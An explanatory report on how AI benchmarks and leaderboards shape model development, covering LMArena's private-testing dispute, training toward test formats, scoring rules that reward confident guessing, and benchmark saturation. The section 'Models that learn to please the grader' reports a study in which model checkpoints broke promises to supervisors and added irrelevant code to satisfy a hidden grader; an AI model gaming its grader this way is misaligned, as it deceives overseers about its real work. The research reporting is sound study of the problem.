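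Three weeks later *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. That is believable, since the calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case. A lucky gain of 15 points based on 1,200 votes would shrink to about 6 points after 2,000 more votes, and to less than 2 after 10,000. But a new model gets most of its attention in the first few days. Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

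Some of the other disagreements were smaller than they looked. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of its data, not 8.8% as the paper implied. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights raises it to 38.6%. LMArena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies, saying that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter variants. In the same reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test several variants, so smaller developers may well not have known that they could.

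Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted only some of them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, compares with them as follows:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Developers receive the results for unreleased variants privately |
| Cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time | No stated cap, "subject to our system's constraints" |
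| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models in the pairings that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena has made other changes that address parts of the criticism. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to contests between models that appear very often. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, a requirement that would have excluded Meta's entry.

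Arena has become less specific about what data it will share and which models might appear more often. In mid-2025 LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. In the current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data". In April 2026 Arena mentioned in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* that new and leading models might appear more often. The current version refers only to adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience.

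The most effective reform would be to publish every variant's score under an anonymous label. Developers could keep their plans secret, and readers would see whether a leading score was the best of two or the best of 27.

### When the scoring rule changes

Arena's newer ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, relies less on votes and more on what happens during a session. One component, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Models therefore earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and making many mistakes gave them many chances to score well. On 30 September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge.

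Two weeks later Arena found a similar fault in a score for recovering from failed computer commands, which gave no credit to an agent whose commands never failed. Correcting it changed the rankings of many models, although the models themselves were the same. The old rules would have favoured a developer that had worked on apologising and trying again over one that had worked on avoiding errors. Arena published both corrections with its reasons, so outsiders could at least see what the earlier scores had rewarded.

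### What rankings do to the people ranked

American law schools had a similar experience with the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. *Rating the Rankings*, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2009), describes interviews with administrators about how the rankings affected their work. One dean said that almost everything they did was now prefaced by "How will this affect our ranking?"

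Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for academics at other schools, who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read the ones they received. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores, because the average test score counted towards the ranking. Some temporarily put weaker students in part-time programmes to improve their figures. This is a lot like a developer withholding its weaker model variants, since the published number improves even though no one has been taught better.

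Interviews are good evidence of why administrators acted as they did, but not of how much change the rankings caused overall. If comparable unranked schools had moved scholarship money just as quickly, some other pressure would probably be responsible. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* documents some effects of rankings on the admissions decisions of both students and schools.

Orr and Kang argue that AI benchmarking has become a sport, in which people compete for recognition under standard rules. They draw on documents from three historical cases: Highleyman's characters, the DARPA contests and the Netflix Prize. The Netflix contest attracted more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries, and some reported refreshing the leaderboard repeatedly in the final hours. Competitors clearly cared about rank, but Netflix cared less, since it never used the winning entry. The case is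 therefore better evidence about competitors than about buyers. The argument would be weaker if leading developers regularly gave up a top score for a cheaper or more reliable model and lost no standing among researchers.

*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) asks why researchers came to like being ranked. Mark Liberman compared speech researchers' constant testing of their own systems to gambling and called it addictive. Campolo suggests that benchmarks also reduce conflict, because researchers who disagree about theory can compare scores instead. The phrase "state of the art" then ties their ambitions to the current best result. When models saturate a test, researchers write a harder one and continue as before.

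Campolo offers these ideas as hypotheses in a short commentary based on earlier histories, with no new data. Evidence that benchmark results regularly start disputes about theory would count against them. In the quarrel over Arena, both sides argued about the rules of the contest and neither wanted to abolish it, which fits Campolo's account fairly well.

*The Benchmark Trap*, published in August 2026, is about who can change those rules. It applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of oppression, in which skilled people can take part in an activity and still be powerless if they have no say over its terms. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but researchers who reject the established ones risk having their work ignored. Users have even less influence, because they can't audit the scores they rely on. The paper also discusses voting sites like Arena, where companies can use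 volunteers' judgements to improve their products, but the volunteers have no way to debate what counts as a good answer.

This is a conceptual argument supported by other people's studies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a literature review, reaches the related conclusion that top scores often take priority over wider social concerns because of competition and commerce. Neither work measures how often challenges to the rules succeed. If poorly funded groups regularly got major leaderboards to change their rules, the claim that they are powerless would be hard to maintain.

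Critics got Arena to list retired models and put a warning label on early scores, but not to cap private variants or publish all the results. They had advantages that most critics lack: a company's computing budget, co-authors at Stanford and Princeton, and private access to the data Arena had sent to Cohere. A group of Swahili-speaking teachers, for example, would probably find it harder to get such changes.

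### The case for leaderboards

Without public leaderboards, buyers would depend more on release announcements, in which each company chooses its own tests and settings. Arena's volunteer voters compare all models in the same way and don't know which company made which answer. Their requests also change from day to day, so a developer can't simply store the answers as it could with a fixed test. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did, which is another advantage of using human voters.

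Arena's leaderboard is fairly open to new entrants. A model qualifies if its weights are public or if people around the world can use it through a public service. A small developer can therefore appear beside Google and OpenAI without first interesting a journal or a large customer, although Arena decides which models it has room to test.

Leaderboards also help outsiders check what companies claim. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score. In the 1960s, researchers could similarly use Highleyman's shared characters to check each other's accuracy figures. The Llama 4 episode embarrassed Arena, but outsiders could at least use the published contests to examine how Meta's customised model had won its votes.

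Even Arena's critics want to repair the ranking rather than close it. In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues wrote that a large, well-run evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal. Hardt points out that ImageNet supported real improvements in models for nearly a decade despite intense competition. But ImageNet's competitors couldn't choose the photographs or the labels, whereas developers can study the tastes of Arena's voters and cater to them.

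### What a rank leaves out

A leaderboard can be accurate and still encourage the wrong work for many users. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares what counts on a leaderboard with what people who build language software want, using the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product.

On a leaderboard, an improvement in accuracy counts only if it moves a model past a competitor. Suppose a simple program scores 78% on some task, an older neural network 81%, and a large modern one 92%. A small, fast model that scores 85% would be useful to many businesses, but it wouldn't rank first. Raising the large model's score to 93% would probably cost far more and help fewer people, yet it would set a new state of the art.

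Most leaderboards also ignore the cost of running a model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list other qualities that a rank usually leaves out, such as speed, energy use, fairness between groups of people, and the ability to handle unusual input. Their paper is an opinion piece built on examples, and one of them shows the limits of their argument. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it came from and kept 97% of its language understanding. Its creators built it because many people wanted a cheaper model, even though no major leaderboard rewarded them. The argument would be much stronger if such models were rare wherever leaderboards ignored cost.

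Cost matters most when ratings are close. If one model leads another by 15 points on Arena, voters prefer its answers 52% of the time. If it also costs three times as much, it may still be worth the price to a hospital or law firm, provided it is also better at their work, but almost certainly not to a company answering millions of routine questions.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that leaderboards require developers to report such costs and let each user decide how to weight them. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, had already built something similar for law schools, an online tool that re-ranked them by whatever a student cared about, including the distance to a Tibetan restaurant. Espeland and Sauder recommend tools of this kind, as well as several competing rankings. They found that business schools, which half a dozen prominent publications ranked, had more freedom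 than law schools, where one magazine dominated.

AI developers now compete in many rankings, including a growing number on Arena. This lets a company specialise, but it also gives every company more chances to announce that it came first. Letting users set the weights in a ranking avoids this problem if the cost figures are accurate. In September 2026 Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and the software that runs them, and found that the choice of software could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. Someone buying a coding agent would therefore need to know the cost of a finished task with the software named, because the model's price alone would be a poor guide.

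## How a published score becomes a training target

A developer can raise its scores without improving any model, by choosing the tests or which variant to enter. It can also train a model to score higher, which costs much more but may make the model better at something customers want. How much better depends on the tasks it was trained on.

### From a coding test to a training run

SWE-bench, the coding test that SWE-bench Verified is based on, contains 2,294 problems that people reported in open-source software. For each problem, the model gets the report and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Unit tests, which are small programs, then check whether the software does what it should. The model earns one point only if its patch passes.

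A team that wants a higher score can start by gathering similar material. Code-hosting sites hold huge numbers of old bug reports, along with the fixes and unit tests that programmers wrote for them. The team can take a project that SWE-bench doesn't use, restore the version from just before a fix, and ask the model to fix the bug. The team then runs the programmers' unit tests to check the model's fix. Developers call a task like this a training environment when it is packaged with the software, the tools and the grading program.

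The model practises by reinforcement learning. It attempts each task several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. In one common method, attempt $i$ gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward for all the attempts at that task:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Suppose two of eight patches pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each failed one has a weight of −0.25. Training pushes the model towards the steps in the successful attempts and away from those in the failed ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The team therefore needs tasks that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

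A data vendor can show customers the value of its training environments by training a small model on them and reporting how much the model's SWE-bench score rose. The vendor therefore has a reason to imitate SWE-bench, even if its customers care about other kinds of programming.

At the end, the team has to pick one of many versions of the model. If it picks by SWE-bench score, SWE-bench has influenced the model even if none of the practice tasks resembled the test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), three of whom did the work at OpenAI, write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including through the choice of data and algorithms. Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 by extensively comparing benchmark scores, according to Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner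 and Hardt (2025) in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

Neither of these statements is about SWE-bench in particular. Scores on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, have risen steeply, but that could be because developers started training for the new test or because their coding agents got much better at programming.

### Similar tasks and leaked answers

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test is different from letting it store the test's answers, much as working through old exam papers is different from seeing the real one in advance. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors call training on similar tasks "training on the test task". They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can badly distort comparisons between models.

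Careful teams screen their training tasks for leaked test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared the full instructions for 1,535 AI agent training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 sets, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an agent can work through a computer's command line. The researchers looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. This kind of check is designed to catch copied questions, so it can't measure how much of a higher Terminal-Bench score comes from practising that style of task.

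To measure that effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 models, which they divided into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that date, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the first stage of training. Newer models might also have had more computing power, so the researchers estimated it for each model as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. They then fitted

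$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on a test, $r$ is the accuracy of blind guessing, $\alpha$ is how quickly accuracy grows with computing power, and $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at the same computing power.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests. The researchers also created a similar lead by giving the extra training to only some copies of the older models. Those copies beat the others by 8.6 points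 on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared again when all the copies received the training.

Another experiment helps to rule out leaked answers. Like MMLU, ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) have four possible answers to each question. The standard method checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it the list of options. Newer models did no better than older ones in this format. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in the MMLU format, which lists the options and asks the model to choose, the newer models had a large lead. If they had memorised the answers, or were better at science and common sense, they should have led in the original format too. They had apparently become better at answering questions in the format used by MMLU, a very influential test.

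At least some of these gains are probably real. A model that works through 600,000 maths problems has probably learned some mathematics, and the lead on GSM8K may largely reflect useful skill that older models could also acquire with fairly little extra training. The gains on MMLU are harder to defend as useful skill, because few customers want answers to multiple-choice questions.

The study is also becoming dated. Its largest models had 70 billion parameters, and it excluded any model whose developer hadn't disclosed the amount of training text, so we can't use it to estimate what share of a current frontier model's score comes from this kind of practice. Outsiders usually can't give a closed model the same extra training as its rivals, so the proposed correction is hardest to apply to the models people most want to compare.

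### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Training for a score also teaches the model whatever the scoring rule rewards, whether or not anyone wanted it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

Their explanation has two stages. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. The researchers show that, under simplified assumptions, a pretrained model should get wrong at least the share of birthdays that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training data contain no errors.

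Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, and the model is 20% sure of its best guess. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence we want a model to have before it answers. If the model's confidence is $p$, an answer then earns on average

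$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) The guess at 20% confidence now scores $0.2 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$, which is much worse than admitting ignorance.

The same rule can reverse a ranking. Imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and are 20% sure of the other 40. One always guesses and the other admits when it doesn't know:

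| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong marking | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the model with 32 false answers leads by eight points, so a developer that keeps the highest-scoring version would keep that model.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A coding agent that says it couldn't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that hands over a broken patch and says it works, although a programmer would much prefer the first. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 and may give partial credit for "I don't know".

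Scoring models only on accuracy can make a more honest model look worse, as happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI released it anyway, so a developer can still choose to give up a little accuracy for honesty.

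In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a simple method for reducing errors looks worthwhile under different scoring rules. They had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the penalty for a mistake in each question, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

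With no penalty, the researchers tested a different remedy, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. That remedy also won, but the result is weaker evidence for the original one. The experiment tests what a score would encourage a team to do. We would need developers' records to learn how often they have dropped a useful method because it lowered accuracy.

When their second paper came out in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues still found that most popular tests rewarded guessing, and still wanted the tests' owners to revise them. They did mention a recent "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Because specialized tests for false answers rarely get onto leaderboards, they want the penalties in tests that developers already care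 about.

### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, such as a set of unit tests or another AI model, determines which attempts succeed. A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developer intended, or by working out what the grader checks for and doing that. As long as the grader checks for what the developer intended, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it is doing.

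*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

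A version from early in training broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The researchers saw a similar trend with harmless preferences about programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, while the influence of other people's preferences changed little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

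This matters for benchmarks because a practice task modelled on a test usually comes with the same kind of marking. In one example the researchers picked out, a model added an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden marking file in its workspace checked for it. A model with this habit could score very well on coding tests but be less reliable in a job where nobody checks every result. It might also do well on tests of honesty for the wrong reason.

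But these versions had no safety training and weren't the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also didn't compare training on benchmark-like tasks with training on other tasks. Training on any automatically graded tasks might have had the same effect, so we can't attribute the effect to published tests in particular.

### Agent benchmarks compared with American jobs

If developers train for the tests they have, it matters which kinds of work the tests cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. The comparison uses O\*NET, a government database of the tasks and activities in 1,016 occupations, and official figures on employment and pay.

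The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but many are nearly identical, so the researchers drew a sample of 10,288. A language model then matched each task to kinds of work and to skills. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

Most of the tasks fell into the "computer and mathematical" group of occupations, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management, law, and architecture and engineering had very few, although people in those jobs also do most of their work on computers:

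| Kind of work | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The tests also covered skills unevenly. Getting information and working with computers dominated the tests, but these two skills account for less than 5% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. Few tests covered dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

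Employment is a debatable yardstick because good software can help people in every occupation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A sensible developer might well start with programming. The figures also depend heavily on how many separate benchmarks exist for each kind of work, because the sample includes 300 tasks each from WorkArena, a test of office software with 16,833 tasks, and SWE-bench, which has 2,294. They don't show which benchmarks developers pay attention to. Weighting the benchmarks by attention might tilt the figures even further towards programming, since developers often highlighted SWE-bench Verified in their 2025 announcements.

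Wang and colleagues write that benchmarks are "a primary driver of agent development", but they assume this and don't test it. To test it, they would need to know how developers divide their training effort, or how much agents have improved at legal work compared with programming, adjusted for difficulty. The study does show that a developer who relied on public agent benchmarks would learn very little about how its product performs in a law office.

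### Famous problems as a benchmark

Mathematics has become a target in another way, because some tests now consist of unsolved problems. Epoch AI built one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, for which each contributor also writes a program to check proposed solutions. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said on its podcast that the requirements are "admittedly somewhat unnatural", since a problem has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by computer. Most questions that mathematicians wonder about don't meet all three requirements.

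AI companies also pursue famous problems that no one has put in a benchmark. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that the push to solve such problems "as a benchmark" was harming their subject. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published the declaration on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the field.

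The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. Their complaint is an instance of Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding, because people needed new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI company that wants to show off its model needs only the solution. The medallists also object to rushed announcements, which leave no time to write up the methods properly or credit earlier work.

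Tao had gone further a few days earlier, writing that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. The companies' choice of target would then change what outsiders work on and share, a stronger effect than a change in the companies' own training.

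More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a dissenting reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which is one of the companies in the race. He points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and says that their idea of understanding has changed before. If a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine, he regards that as a discovery about the problem.

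The other reply, by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, seems to judge the declaration more fairly. He agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but says that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for results. Mathematicians gave famous problems their prestige, and the companies chose targets that the whole profession had already agreed were impressive.

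The medallists are well placed to judge what is happening to mathematics, but they drafted the declaration within about a week, and it contains no figures on how many researchers have changed their plans. It is also mostly about how companies use models that can already do advanced mathematics, and doesn't show whether the wish to solve famous problems led companies to train for mathematics in the first place.

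### Would developers have trained for the same abilities anyway?

Work in programming and mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can run a patch against unit tests or compare a number with the right answer thousands of times an hour, but no program can reliably decide whether a manager handled a dispute well. Automatic checking makes it easier both to write a benchmark and to do reinforcement learning. Developers might therefore have made the most progress in these two subjects even if nobody had published a score.

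Wang and colleagues themselves support this explanation, concluding that "methodological convenience" explains the choice of agent benchmarks better than employment or economic value does. If so, convenience could have shaped both the tests and the abilities, and the match between them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR, provides some further support. In it, an AI agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as it likes, so it can always check what the result should do. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, said on Epoch AI's podcast that models could do many of the tasks before it came out. One was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Developers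 can't have trained models for a score that didn't exist yet, but they had trained them on plenty of other programming, some of it probably aimed at other coding tests.

Profit is another likely reason programming attracts so much effort. Developers sell coding agents to businesses and use them to write their own software, so they would want better ones even without SWE-bench. But profit alone doesn't explain this very well, because management has hardly any agent benchmarks even though American employers spend a great deal in total on managers' pay. Programming probably stands out because it is both valuable and easy to check.

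Public tests would also matter less if companies mainly used private ones to guide development. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* says that researchers at frontier developers leave academic benchmarks to the marketing department and rely on human judges. Surge AI is a vendor with a commercial interest in this view, and the post is careless in places, such as where it applies FutureHouse's error estimate for chemistry and biology questions to the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. Still, the basic claim is plausible, since developers run many more tests than they announce.

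Private tests also influence development, but the company chooses what they measure, and outsiders can't see that choice. These tests may resemble the public ones fairly closely, because a company that plans to announce a SWE-bench score will want to estimate it beforehand. Kalai and his colleagues say that scores influence the whole of development, and they don't distinguish between public and private scores.

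Scores on different tests, including some safety tests, tend to rise together. This pattern let Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict a model's missing scores from a few others. A higher SWE-bench score may therefore come from a larger model or better training data that helped with everything. But a developer that trains hard for one coding test will probably also improve on the others.

Some results are hard to explain by general improvement, however. The small model that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data improved on Arena-style questions but not on MMLU. In the experiment with ARC and HellaSwag, newer models were ahead only when the questions were formatted like MMLU's. Checkability can't explain that difference, because a computer can mark both formats equally easily, and neither can profit, unless customers had suddenly started wanting models that were better at multiple-choice questions.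 In that case, at least, the most likely explanation is that developers were training for the tests people used to compare their models.

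## How benchmarks wear out and who picks their successors

If developers train for the tests that others use to judge them, those tests probably won't stay useful for long. Ott and colleagues found in their 2022 survey of benchmarks that a large share had quickly come close to saturation, and that gains often arrived in bursts nobody had predicted. But they didn't define saturation numerically or study why some tests last longer than others. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to do both for 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. By their measure, 29 were highly saturated.

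### Putting a number on saturation

The measure starts with the gap between the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$. It divides that gap by its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}} \qquad\qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective test size, is the square root of the number of questions. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

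For a test with 10,000 questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, $R$ is 0.49 and $S$ is 0.78, which is high saturation. If they score 60% and 40%, the standard error is about 7 points, $R$ is 2.9 and $S$ is 0.0002.

The square root has a large effect on these results. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the two-point gap in the first case would be almost five standard errors and $S$ would be practically zero, so the test would separate the two models very clearly by ordinary statistical standards. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the size of the largest ones would otherwise outweigh everything else in the formula. When they used the full size, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the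 rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed at the same one of five saturation levels. We can be fairly confident about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much less confident that nearly half are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling. In both cases the best models have nearly the same score. On a saturated test they are also near the highest score possible, while on a stagnated one they are stuck below it, perhaps because they share a weakness or because the test is too noisy to separate them. MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, is saturated, with an $S$ of 0.92. LiveBench, a mixed set of questions that its makers regularly update, has an even higher $S$ of 0.99, although its top scores are only about 79%. The count of 29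 therefore includes both kinds. Throwing out every stagnated test would be a mistake, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

### Which tests last

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, had clear scoring rules and public documentation, and had a reasonably current leaderboard. A search of highly cited papers added two candidates. They then added more tests of kinds that were scarce, such as multilingual ones, so that they could check six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark wear out:

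| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests, compared with multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | More saturated, but also older |
| Machine-written or mixed tests, compared with human-written ones | Several groups | Expert-written tests did better at similar ages; fully machine-written ones are too new to judge |
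| Multiple-choice and similar tests, compared with open-ended ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests | All 60 | A modest rise with age; no clear effect of popularity after adjusting for age |
| Tests built from templates, compared with free-form ones | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

Age confounds several of these comparisons because it is related to both the kind of test and saturation. Suppose 60% of old tests and 30% of new ones are saturated, whatever their language. If three quarters of English-only tests are old but only one quarter of multilingual tests are, then 52.5% of English-only tests and 37.5% of multilingual ones will be saturated, a 15-point gap due entirely to age.

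Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference in saturation between English-only and multilingual tests to age, because the English-only tests were 48.9 months old on average and the multilingual ones 32.9. Age may explain less than they suggest. The share of saturated tests rose only from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant by itself. At that rate, 16 extra months would account for about five percentage points.

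In a model that included all the factors together, age and test size had the most consistent effects, and larger tests were less saturated. The result for size is partly circular, because the number of questions is an input to the index. If the first test in the example had 40,000 questions and the same scores, its $S$ would fall from 0.78 to 0.61.

The finding on private tests is based on only four of them, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy. It has attracted attention because many people regard secrecy as the obvious protection. Until a private test saturates, its scores are easier to believe because secrecy stops models from memorising the answers. But even a private test that works perfectly will eventually saturate, because models can still get better at the task.

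Having experts write the tests looks more promising. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, as an example of one that had resisted saturation for years. Scores on the series have since risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private questions of ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Expert-written tests may also last longer only because their questions are harder, in which case equally hard tests by other people would last as long.

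Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests with new questions, but their own examples offer little support for this. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both get new questions regularly, yet their indices are 0.99 and 0.77. New questions prevent memorisation, but they have to be harder than the old ones to separate models that can already do the task.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%. By August, the best score Agarwal and Jain found was 30.2%, from Claude Opus 5. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

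The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the games to the model, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI objected to an earlier version of the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It let its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its previous reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

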